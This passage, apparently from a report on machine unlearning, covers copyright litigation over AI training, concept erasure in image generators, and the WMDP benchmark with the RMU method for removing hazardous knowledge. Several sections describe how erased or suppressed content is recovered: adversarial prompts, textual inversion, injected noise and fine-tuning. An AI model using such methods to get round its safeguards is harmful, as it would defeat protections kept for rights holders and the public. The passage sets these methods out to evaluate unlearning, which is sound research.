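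In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's outputs, as PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports. Anthropic replied in April that training on lyrics is fair use, the American defence for certain unlicensed uses, and that it is users who cause any lyrics to appear. In a Munich court, Suno had made the same argument about users and lost. Judge Lee heard the fair-use arguments on 21 October without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a Friday hearing that autumn she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue. In early November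 a federal judge in California dismissed publishers' claims over a further 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend the complaint.

### Articles the model never saw

ANI, one of India's largest news agencies, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court over the use of its articles and asked for an interim injunction, which the court refused on 24 July 2026. ANI had a list of works but no evidence that the models had memorised them. ANI's examples of infringing answers couldn't prove memorisation because they concerned articles published after the relevant models had finished training, as BananaIP explains. ChatGPT had also reported the facts in different words, and copyright doesn't protect facts.

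Unlearning would have made no difference to those answers. A model can't have learned an article that didn't exist when it was trained, so ChatGPT most likely looked up the news on the web.

On training, the court found that OpenAI's temporary storage of the articles engaged ANI's right to control reproduction. But it classified the storage as fair dealing, an exception in Indian law for private use and research, and found nothing in the statute that expressly excludes commercial users. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* stresses that these findings are provisional. The suit continues, and the findings don't bind the court at trial.

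### How hard is it to get the song out?

No American court has yet decided whether a model contains copies of the works it memorised. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) try to predict the answer. Cooper co-wrote the studies that extracted whole books from language models. Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI developers in several of these cases, though he had no such clients when the article appeared.

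US law defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed", which means stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work, with a machine if necessary. A compressed music file clearly qualifies as a copy of the music, while Microsoft Word clearly isn't a copy of the *Harry Potter* novels, even though it can display their full text if a user types it in. Lemley and Cooper suggest that the difference lies in how much the user has to supply, since opening a file takes only its name, but getting a novel out of Word requires the user to enter the whole text.

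A language model can fall on either side of this line, depending on the book. Llama 3.1 70B produces the first *Harry Potter* book from a few opening words, every time, so Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy in it. The same model doesn't produce *Sandman Slim* even after thousands of attempts, so it contains no copy of that book in any useful legal sense. Other works appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts, and Lemley and Cooper think the model probably doesn't contain copies of those.

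For this middle group, they argue that a model defines an enormous tree of possible texts. If the branch that matches a book counts as stored, so do all the others, and a model that fits on a single computer would contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They also give the best reply, which is that a passage with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing is far more likely than the alternatives, each of which might have a chance of one in a hundred million. Only training on the passage can explain such a difference.

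Counting attempts is also less straightforward than it looks. Take a passage of 50 text fragments that the model continues correctly with probability 0.1%. If every fragment is equally likely, each has a probability of

$$0.001^{1/50} \approx 0.87$$

A program that draws fragments at random according to their probabilities will need about a thousand attempts on average to produce the passage. If it always picks the most likely fragment instead, it will produce the passage every time, because a fragment with a probability of 87% is more likely than any alternative. Whoever runs an open-weight model can choose between these settings without changing the model, so "a thousand attempts" may describe the user's software more than the model.

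If Lemley and Cooper are right, suppression could change the legal answer in two ways. First, training that makes a book very hard to extract might mean that the model no longer contains a copy of it. Second, for a chatbot on a company's own servers, filters might change the answer even if the model contains a copy, because US courts ignore trivial copying and consider how easily anyone could observe the copied work. Lemley and Cooper admit that this second argument would extend existing law, and they cite an empirical study in which defendants who pleaded triviality usually lost.

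This is a legal claim about what counts as a copy. It doesn't imply that suppressing memorised text removes it from the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann had already pointed out in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that a setting can change how often memorised text appears without changing how much of it is in the model. Lemley and Cooper agree. In their view, a model can have memorised a song in the technical sense without containing a copy of it in the legal sense.

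A serious weakness of the test is that its result can change while the model stays the same, because researchers keep finding better ways to extract text. A developer might suppress a novel in 2026, publish the model, and learn in 2027 that a new attack recovers the text with one prompt. Under the test, the model would then contain a copy, and so would every download of it. The worry isn't only theoretical, since Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning to restore recitation that chatbot training had suppressed. But fine-tuning also changes the model, and it isn't clear whether a court would treat that as extracting the book or as making a new model. Lemley and Cooper accept that the result will vary with the state of extraction research, and would prefer a law based only on outputs.

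The Delhi case fits the prediction, since ANI extracted nothing. The Munich court agreed that a model can contain some works and not others, but it set a much lower bar, finding copies of songs that took up to 176 attempts to produce. Lemley and Cooper think that a user is unlikely to try a thousand times for something available elsewhere. The court instead considered all users together. Since Suno had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024, the court reasoned, even a song that appears once in 176 attempts reaches the public. On that view, making a song a hundred times rarer may not help much, since a million requests at one in 17,600 would still produce about 57 copies.

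The difficulty of reproducing a song did help Suno against GEMA's claim that it had made the songs available on demand. The court rejected that claim because someone who needs 176 attempts to get a song can't get it at a time of their choosing. When it considered American law, the court left open whether the parameters were copies. European courts also disagree with each other, as an English court had found, on different evidence, that an image generator was not a copy of its training pictures.

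### Copying that has already happened

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that all of this is beside the point. In their view, a developer who copied works unlawfully in order to train a model remains liable whatever happens to the model later. To make the claim as strong as possible, they assume that unlearning works perfectly:

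$$P^*(y \mid x) = P_{\text{retrained}}(y \mid x)$$

Even if the repaired system gives each output $y$ exactly the same probability as a model retrained without the infringing data would, for every input $x$, they say the developer has gained nothing legally, except perhaps lower damages.

Their main reason is that the developer had already infringed when it downloaded the songs, and did so again when it trained on them. Unlearning the songs afterward may reduce the penalty, but it doesn't undo the infringement.

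Utsunomiya and colleagues' second reason is that the parameters remain a fixed copy of the work, because someone could recover the work with an extraction attack even if a filter hides it from ordinary users. This is a good argument against relying on filters, but not against the perfect unlearning they have just assumed. If the repaired model responds to every input exactly as the retrained one does, no prompt can extract a song from it any better than from a model that was never trained on it. Further training might still reveal a difference between the two models, but they don't show that this difference amounts to a copy, as their argument requires.

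They also argue that the developer shouldn't keep the profits, because it saved the cost of licences and got its product to market sooner, and deleting the data afterwards doesn't take away that lead. This seems right about the saved money and time. But they also assume that the model no longer performs any better for having seen the data, so a court would have less reason to act against the model itself.

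The completed-act argument depends on the training having been unlawful, which Utsunomiya and colleagues assume. The Delhi court provisionally found the opposite. So did two federal judges in California in 2025, in cases authors brought against Anthropic and Meta. In the Anthropic case, *Bartz*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, as BakerHostetler summarises. Under that ruling, unlearning would do nothing about the pirated library, just as Utsunomiya and colleagues say, and it wouldn't be needed to excuse the training, which was already lawful.

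In the Suno judgment, the Munich court found that Suno's downloads and backup copies in the United States infringed American copyright, whether or not the finished model was a copy. Unlearning could not change that finding. But the court rejected Suno's fair-use defence largely because the model reproduced the songs in its outputs. It distinguished two California cases because the books in those cases had not reappeared in the outputs users saw. The court said that a model that memorises a song and regenerates it transforms nothing. The outputs were therefore relevant to whether the training had been lawful, and a developer who had prevented memorisation before releasing the model would have had a better defence.

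The timing probably matters a great deal. Suppressing a song before the model's release could help show that the developer was only analysing it. Suppressing it after a lawsuit, when users have already received copies, looks much more like the returned bicycle. The court also counted the way Suno obtained the recordings as bad faith. Developers can be liable under contract as well. If a licence allows only research use, training a commercial product on the data breaches it, and changing the model doesn't repair the breach.

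Utsunomiya and colleagues recommend that developers save copies of the model throughout training, as in SISA, and go back to an earlier one if a source turns out to be unlawful. This could be practical for a source added in the last week of training, but lyrics are scattered through the whole training set.

### Deleting the whole model

The harshest remedy is to make a company destroy its model, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. American regulators have used it in privacy and consumer-protection cases. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. It imposed similar terms on the weight-loss company WW in 2022, over children's data, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition in its shops. Because the company loses the product as well as the data,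 it can't just pay a fine and keep what it built without consent.

These were specialised models, built largely from data that the companies shouldn't have used. Any one publisher's songs, by contrast, are a tiny part of a general language model's training data. US copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* has asked for the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its articles. Lemley and Cooper think a court would have good reasons of fairness to refuse.

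None of the rulings described here orders unlearning, though it looks like the obvious middle course. Judge Lee wasn't asked to order it, and the Munich court prohibited results but left the method to Suno. Unlearning would probably first enter a copyright case in this way, as one method a developer could use to comply with an order that doesn't mention it. The developer would bear the risk that the method fails, and Lemley and Cooper warn that completely removing a work from an existing model is very difficult and perhaps impossible.

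Settlements can avoid the need to verify unlearning. Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy its pirated book files, but not the models it had trained. This may have been better for the authors, because a payment is easy to verify, while checking a promise that Claude had forgotten a novel would have required years of testing and arguments about the results.

### "We can always take it back out"

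Some AI companies nevertheless offer removal as a reason for musicians to sign up. According to *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), an article on the music-business site Hypebot, they tell musicians that their work can be taken out of a model if they later dislike how it is used. The article compares unlearning a song to getting the eggs back out of a baked cake. Chris Castle of the site MusicTechPolicy calls the companies' claim practically fiction, and has set up a collection of research on the subject for musicians to consult.

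Castle's most useful point is that a contract can promise to leave a song out of *future* training, which is easy to do, without covering the model that has already learned it. A musician who reads "we will remove your work" could easily think it covers both. Licences are rarely published, so it is hard to know whether any company has made a legally enforceable promise to remove a song from an existing model.

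The cake comparison applies only to ordinary models, which are trained on everything together. A company that expects withdrawals can train separate components on separate catalogues and switch one off when its licence ends, as the developers of one small language model did with the *Harry Potter* books. It is unclear whether this would work for a commercial music generator. The guarantee of removal also covers only the copies in that catalogue, so the model could still learn the tune from a cover version elsewhere in the training data.

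Houghton also lists output filters among the developments in "audio unlearning" that musicians should follow, although a filter leaves the song in the model. A musician negotiating a licence would do better to ask for terms that specify which recordings and compositions the promise to unlearn covers, which existing models it applies to, who may test them, and what the company pays if a model produces the song again.

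## Characters and artistic styles in image generators

A song is a fairly narrow target for unlearning because its versions share a tune. A cartoon character appears in many poses and also on toys, T-shirts and costumes, and an artist's style has no fixed content. Copyright can protect a character, and *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) mentions a Chinese case in which an image service was held liable for generating the superhero Ultraman. A style, in pictures as in prose, is closer to an unprotected idea. Despite this legal difference, most unlearning methods for image generators treat both characters and styles as concepts to erase by name.

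### From noise to picture

Most of these methods are for diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and, at each step, predicts the noise and removes some of it, typically over about 50 steps.

At each step the model makes two predictions, one with the user's prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt. The program combines them:

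$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture at step $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. The bracket contains the difference that the prompt makes. Multiplying it by a number $\alpha$ greater than 1, such as 7.5, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

### Steering away from an artist's name

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned this guidance around. They trained a copy of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, so that its prediction for an unwanted name would match

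$$\epsilon_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{name}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{name}}$ are the original model's predictions for the same unfinished picture with an empty prompt and with the name, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The minus sign makes the prompt push the picture the opposite way.

A prediction consists of thousands of numbers. Suppose one of them is 0.20 for the empty prompt and 0.50 for "Van Gogh". The name adds 0.30, so with $\eta = 1$ the new target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. If training reaches this target and leaves the empty-prompt prediction alone, the combined predictions are:

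| | Original model | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Van Gogh" | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Combined, with $\alpha = 7.5$ | 2.45 | −2.05 |

The original model moved 2.25 from the empty-prompt value towards Van Gogh, and the edited one moves 2.25 away from him.

The training uses no paintings, only the artist's name, which takes the place of a forget set. The edited model starts a picture from the name, a frozen copy of the original model computes a target for that unfinished picture, and the program adjusts the edited model's parameters to bring its output closer to the target. This is repeated 1,000 times. Gandikota and colleagues say they weren't trying to reproduce a model trained without certain images, since an artist's style may come from a large and unknown part of the training data.

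"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tests two versions of its method. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the image. ESD-u changes the other layers, which help to draw things whether or not the prompt names them. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed some of its features from other painters' styles, so the paper recommends ESD-x for artists. But ESD-x leaves most of the network unchanged, and that part may still be able to produce Van Gogh's style. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that nobody can undo the erasure, even with access to the parameters.

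In a study of five modern artists and series, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as a set of real works. Other real works by the artist averaged 3.85. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, about the same as works by a similar human artist (3.16). After ESD-x, the imitations' average fell to 1.12. All the prompts for these imitations contained the artist's name, so the study can't show whether a user could get the style by describing it.

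### Gone, or detached from the name?

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of bringing back erased concepts. They erased ten kinds of object and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. STEREO is a later erasure method that searches for prompts that revive a concept and trains the model against them.

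| Test | ESD-x | ESD-u | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the name | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Artificial word found by a search | 65.9 | 31.8 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Finishing a picture the original model began | 54.8 | 36.9 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Extra noise at every step | 30.7 | 27.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated concepts (higher is better) | 71.3 | 70.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

ESD-x had mostly removed the link between the name and the picture. Gradient ascent withstood all of these tests, but it made the model much worse at drawing everything else.

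Two of the tests give the model some help. Textual inversion, the search for an artificial word, was developed to teach models new subjects from a few pictures, so it may supply part of what it finds. The other test starts from a picture that the original model has worked on for 10 of the 50 steps, which already contains traces of the concept. Adding random noise supplies no such information, although Lu and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. The 30.7% for ESD-x in the noise test is therefore better evidence that the concept survived.

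The averages also reflect objects more than art, because only three of the 13 concepts were styles. For styles, the paper reports individual cases. One model that had supposedly unlearned Van Gogh could still fill in a masked part of *The Starry Night* recognisably. Another produced his style again when it took over generating a picture after only five steps.

In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) used the ESD method to erase Mickey Mouse, a protected character, from an image generator. A classifier then recognised him in none of the images made from his name. They next had a language model write prompts that misspelled the name or described him without using it. Each of these prompts produced more images classified as Mickey than the name did, and half of them raised the share by about 30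 percentage points. For Van Gogh's style, erased with another method, some prompts raised the share of images classified as his style by 60 to 80 points.

The classifier had to choose between the target and ten similar concepts, so a picture that barely resembled Mickey could count as him if it looked even less like the alternatives, such as Donald Duck. A court would have to look at the pictures themselves. The test still shows that a developer who tries only prompts that use the target's name will overestimate how much was erased.

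### Damage to the neighbours

Erasing Mickey Mouse also affected Donald Duck, Goofy and Winnie the Pooh, more than it affected characters less similar to him. Disney would probably not object to losing Donald and Goofy as well, but another studio might object if it had licensed its own cartoon animals to the developer and they were affected.

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that some damage of this kind is unavoidable. They tested thirteen methods on object categories such as horses and castles, and none both erased the target strongly and preserved related concepts well. STEREO let the target reappear for only 3.5% of indirect prompts, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse, but scored 18 out of 100 for preserving related concepts. SEOT, which alters the prompt's internal representation rather than the model's parameters,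 scored 85 for preservation but let the target reappear for 24.5% of indirect prompts.

Their explanation is that related concepts occupy overlapping regions of the model's internal representation. They prove, under assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves, that

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $\gamma$ is the average change to the representations of other concepts, $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with them, $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, and $L$ measures how strongly the pictures respond to internal changes. For complete erasure $\varepsilon$ is zero. The estimated overlap is 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles, so with the same $L$, the minimum damage is three times as high for horses. The actual damage can be higher than the minimum in either case.

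The choice of neighbours makes this result look worse than it is. The neighbours of horses include mares and foals, and mares alone account for an overlap of 0.78. The neighbours of dogs include puppies and labradors. A model that has forgotten dogs *should* fail to draw a puppy, so STEREO's score of 1.8 for preserving the neighbours of dogs is partly a success. The damage to donkeys and zebras is a real drawback, as is STEREO's score of only 32 for castles, whose overlap with palaces and fortresses was small.

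General quality scores may not reflect any of this. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that STEREO erased the target in 96.3% of cases, while a score for how well ordinary pictures match their prompts fell only from 25.75 to 24.74. Another method, SAeUron, erased the target every time, but its score dropped to 14.07. A developer who saw only these figures would choose STEREO and might not notice that donkeys were missing from its pictures.

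Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that models preserve unrelated concepts better when each erased concept is replaced with a substitute chosen for it than when all are replaced with the same neutral one.

It isn't clear what counts as damage when a model unlearns a style. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also affect Edvard Munch's. Copyright law doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't require anyone to erase either style.

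### Models that recognise characters

Vision-language models take a picture as input and answer questions about it in words. In *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026) built a benchmark called CoVUBench to test whether such a model can forget a copyrighted character or logo. Like TOFU, the benchmark uses invented material. They generated 20 characters and logos, showed each in many forms, including 3D figures and T-shirt prints, and searched trademark databases and the web for real designs that looked too similar. They fine-tuned two models on the images and then had them forget 5% of the training data.

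For the larger model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results were:

| Method | Key facts forgotten | Forgotten with new pictures and questions | Fluency on other characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 82.1% | 86.4% | 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed answers | 72.1% | 73.1% | 51.6 |
| NPO | 42.5% | 39.2% | 60.9 |
| Training to refuse | 11.3% | 10.2% | 72.0 |
| Gradient difference | 7.5% | 10.7% | 53.8 |

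Fluency was 78.2 before unlearning. When the researchers enlarged the forget set to 20% of the data, the first three methods removed all the targeted content, but fluency on the other characters fell to zero.

Both versions of gradient ascent worked much better on questions that named the character than on questions that paired a picture with the phrase "the character shown in the image". Forgetting depended heavily on the name, as it did with Mickey.

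Kwon and colleagues instead attribute the failures of the last two methods to a superficial habit of refusing to answer, but their figures don't support this. After training to refuse, the model still gave nearly 89% of the key facts, so it can't have refused most of the time. Their explanation rests on a separate score that is supposed to be high when an answer differs from the correct one. The methods that forgot least have the highest scores, so the scale may be reversed.

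The benchmark's link to copyright is also weak. A model that identifies Mickey Mouse in a picture has copied nothing Disney owns, and a developer who wants to block pictures of a character needs a program that recognises that character. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing Spider-Man from an image generator doesn't remove him from the whole system if the filter still has to recognise him.

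### Mickey without the studio's pictures

All the methods described so far start from a model trained on images of the character. CommonCanvas comes close to showing what happens when a developer leaves the studio's pictures out of the training data from the start.

The developers of this family of image generators trained it on about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work under stated conditions. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), people judged the largest model comparable to Stable Diffusion 2, although it had less than 3% as many training images as the LAION collection. Bogen and colleagues report that the training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet the model drew a recognisable Mickey when they entered the prompt "Mickey Mouse".

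Mickey Mouse had entered the training data through personal photographs, such as those from visits to Disney World. A visitor who photographs a costumed Mickey can license the photograph but has no right to license Disney's character, so even a genuinely licensed picture contained a design that the licence did not cover.

The name "Mickey Mouse" may have entered the training data through the captions. The openly licensed pictures lacked suitable captions, so the developers used an existing model to generate them. If that model recognised the mouse in a photograph and named it in the caption, the name came from the other data that model had been trained on. Checking the pictures' licences wouldn't reveal this.

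If Disney supplied every film frame, poster and drawing it owns, and a developer deleted them all perfectly from an ordinary image generator, the visitors' photographs would still be in the retain set. The retrained model could learn Mickey from them, as CommonCanvas did. Preventing that would mean adding the photographs to the forget set, and it would then be hard to know where to stop. Bogen and colleagues ask whether an image of a person in a Spider-Man Halloween costume belongs in the set, and note that removing everything related to spiders, comic books or the colours red and blue would destroy far more than Spider-Man.

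The forget set would also have to distinguish between versions of Mickey Mouse. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* explains that the early Mickey of *Steamboat Willie* is in the public domain in the United States, while the familiar gloved version is still protected. An erasure method that steers away from the words "Mickey Mouse" would remove both versions.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* adds that CommonCanvas also draws SpongeBob SquarePants, and treats this as generalisation to something absent from the model's training data. That is hard to believe, because the name alone is not enough for a model to infer that SpongeBob is yellow, square and wearing trousers. He was much more likely in the training data too, perhaps on a toy or a balloon in somebody's photograph.

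The paper's main conclusion, which doesn't depend on that explanation, is that developers should stop trying to match the retrained model and instead guarantee limits on outputs, such as at most a 5% chance of an infringing picture. At that rate, a million requests could still yield 50,000 infringing pictures. The paper also concedes that the guarantee can fail when users probe the model in ways the test data didn't cover, which is how the indirect prompts got the model to draw Mickey again.

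### When removing an artist changes nothing

CommonCanvas shows that a model can still generate a character when the owner's pictures are removed from the training data. In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT reported more generally that, in models trained on enough data, removing an image often makes no difference to a given output. They published the study in *Nature Communications*, and MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes it.

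Researchers would normally have to retrain a model to find out what it would have generated without a certain picture. Dai and Gifford instead built "diffusion ensembles", sets of many small models trained on different slices of the data. To remove a picture, they switch off every small model trained on it. As with SISA, the removal is exact, but only if the developer builds the system this way from the start. By standard measures, the ensembles' pictures were about as good as those of 24 conventional models trained on the same data.

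For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford removed different pieces of training data and measured how far the result moved. They call the largest movement the counterfactual radius:

$$r(x) = \max_i\, d(x, x_{-i})$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $x_{-i}$ is the version generated without piece $i$, and $d$ is a measure of difference. Across 24 ensembles, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images, the radius shrank as an inverse power of the number of images. If the power were one half, for example, going from 256 to 160,000 images would make the radius 25 times smaller.

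The pattern also appeared when researchers trained 1,282 separate models at small scale, and when they always removed the same fraction of the data. In the larger models, removing any single image, all of one artist's work, or every photograph of one person often left the output unchanged. MIT calls this attribution decay. Gifford suggests it bears on whether a model's pictures are derivative works, meaning works based on someone else's.

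### What an unchanged picture proves

An artist who sues over a generated picture in the United States has to prove copying, because creating something similar independently doesn't infringe. Bogen and colleagues anticipated that developers would defend themselves with a model retrained without the artist's work. If that model produces the same picture, the developer can say that the work didn't cause it. The MIT study finds that many outputs don't depend on any one training image, so this defence seems to be available for many generated pictures.

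Dai argues that a piece of data isn't responsible for an output if removing it changes nothing, and that if this holds for each piece in turn, no piece is responsible. But several pieces can each make the others unnecessary. Suppose a model learns Mickey from 1,000 photographs taken by visitors, any 200 of which would have been enough. Removing any one photograph wouldn't change the output, so testing them one at a time would suggest that none mattered, even though removing all 1,000 would leave the model unable to produce Mickey.

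How much an unchanged picture proves therefore depends on what the tester removed:

| Removed from the training data | If the model still draws Mickey |
|---|---|
| One studio image | The other studio images may have been enough |
| All the studio's images | Visitors' photographs, toys or fan art may have been enough |
| Every picture that shows him | This is good evidence of independent creation |

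Dai and Gifford went beyond the first row by removing all of an artist's work. This covers the artist's own repetitions of a motif, but other people's copies and photographs of the work can remain. CommonCanvas belongs in the second row. Disney could argue that the model had access to its design through the photographs, and Bogen and colleagues note that access is one kind of evidence for copying. Nobody can be sure of reaching the third row with billions of images from the web.

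The scale of the experiments also matters, because even 160,000 images is a small fraction of CommonCanvas's 70 million. The trend suggests that a typical image would matter even less in a larger model. However, famous pictures appear many times on the web, and Gandikota and colleagues note that diffusion models can memorise images. A model could reproduce a poster that appeared 500 times in its training data, and removing one copy would make no difference.

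The finding is also least likely to hold when the prompt names an artist. Stable Diffusion could imitate the style of the painter Kelly McKernan, for example. A model trained without any of McKernan's paintings, or other people's copies of them, would have little to associate with that name. If it produced a completely different picture from the same prompt, McKernan would have good evidence that the paintings had shaped the first picture. But if the first picture had borrowed only a style, this evidence wouldn't establish infringement.

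A changed picture can also mislead because training is random, so a single comparison between a model trained with the work and one trained without it proves little. A careful tester would train many models of each kind and compare how often the disputed picture appears. Dai and Gifford's ensembles avoid this problem because the remaining components stay exactly the same when others are switched off. Switching off components is therefore a better test of causation than ordinary retraining, but it works only for models built as ensembles.

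For an ordinary model, unlearning could provide a test that takes less computation. *GUDA* briefly trains the existing model further to estimate how much a group of images, such as those in one style, contributed to an output. The estimate can be no more accurate than the unlearning. The experiments on neighbouring concepts suggest that erasing one painter's style might also damage similar painters' styles, in which case the test could attribute their influence to the first painter.

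Gifford wants companies to adopt the ensemble design so that they can prove their outputs aren't derived from any individual's work. But the proof would show only that an output doesn't depend on any one training image, so an ensemble trained on enough different people's photographs of Mickey Mouse could still generate the character.

James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor and co-author of the paper by Bogen and colleagues, is more cautious in MIT's article. He expects attribution to fail for interesting models, which would leave courts to find other ways of deciding whether a similarity is copying or coincidence. That shouldn't be difficult for Mickey, since nobody will believe that a model invented him independently, but it is harder for an unknown illustrator. A record that the illustrator's drawings were in the training set, together with a close match in the output, would probably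 help more than an experiment in removing them.

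## Hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge

Tracing an output to particular training data matters much less for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network than for data that belong to someone. Nobody owns this knowledge, much of it comes from published research, and a model that has it is equally dangerous whichever documents it learned from. Developers who want to remove it are therefore attempting concept removal from the start. They want to remove the model's ability to help people do these things, and any forget set contains only a sample of the relevant material.

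### A test built from neighbouring facts

The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (March 2024). It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. AI companies already had tests for dangerous abilities but kept them private, so outside researchers couldn't use them to compare ways of reducing the risk.

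A public list of questions about how to build weapons would itself be dangerous, so the benchmark's questions cover knowledge close to the hazardous kind, such as earlier steps in the same work, neighbouring topics and individual components. This knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind than general biology and ordinary computing, which a model should keep, but the benchmark leaves out actual instructions for an attack. The assumption is that a model that has lost this related knowledge will also have lost most of the hazardous knowledge.

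Li and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on the public questions with its accuracy on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. The two were close, both before and after unlearning. This is fair evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous questions of the same type, but it doesn't show that accuracy on either set predicts whether someone could make a weapon.

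Unlike TOFU, WMDP also doesn't rely on facts added in a short final round of training. *ICCU* (2026) explains that models pick up much of the hazardous material in their main training run, so researchers can test unlearning on a model as its developer released it. But there is then no model retrained without that material to compare against, so researchers usually aim for a score of 25%, which is expected from guessing among four answers.

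### Scrambling the signal

Li and colleagues released the benchmark together with an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which was one of the methods in the TOFU stress test. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every fragment of text into a list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains one fairly early layer and the two before it to produce useless activations for hazardous text and the usual activations for everything else. It does this with two losses:

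$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set and $x_r$ is one from the retain set, containing $L_f$ and $L_r$ fragments respectively. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ are the activations for fragment $t$ in the edited and the original model. $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets the size of the target activations. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$.

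Suppose the activations were two numbers instead of thousands, and $\mathbf{u}$ was (0.6, 0.8). For Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, Li and colleagues set $c$ to 6.5, which would make the target (3.9, 5.2). If the activations for a fragment of a hazardous passage start at (1, −2), the forget loss is $2.9^2 + 7.2^2 \approx 60$. Training moves the activations for every fragment of hazardous text towards this same target, whatever its content. The later layers then receive almost the same signal for all the fragments, and it is much stronger than the signals they normally handle, so they can't process it properly.

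On a harmless passage, the retain loss starts at zero because the two models still produce the same activations. If the edit shifts a fragment of those activations from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9), the loss is only 0.02. This loss is multiplied by $\alpha$, which was 1,200 for Zephyr, so the shift adds 24 to the total. The large penalty keeps the activations that reach later layers nearly unchanged on ordinary text, so the model answers as it used to.

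The forget set for biology was the research papers on which the WMDP questions were based. For cybersecurity it was passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that another language model had rated as detailed and offensive in purpose. The retain set was text from Wikipedia. RMU never trains on the questions themselves, and Li and colleagues present it as generalising from a limited sample. This is a modest claim for biology, since the questions came from the same papers used for training.

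The original scores, before and after RMU, were:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. Older methods did far worse. SCRUB, for example, left Zephyr's biology score at 43.8%, lowered its MMLU score to 51.2%, and nearly destroyed its ability to hold a conversation.

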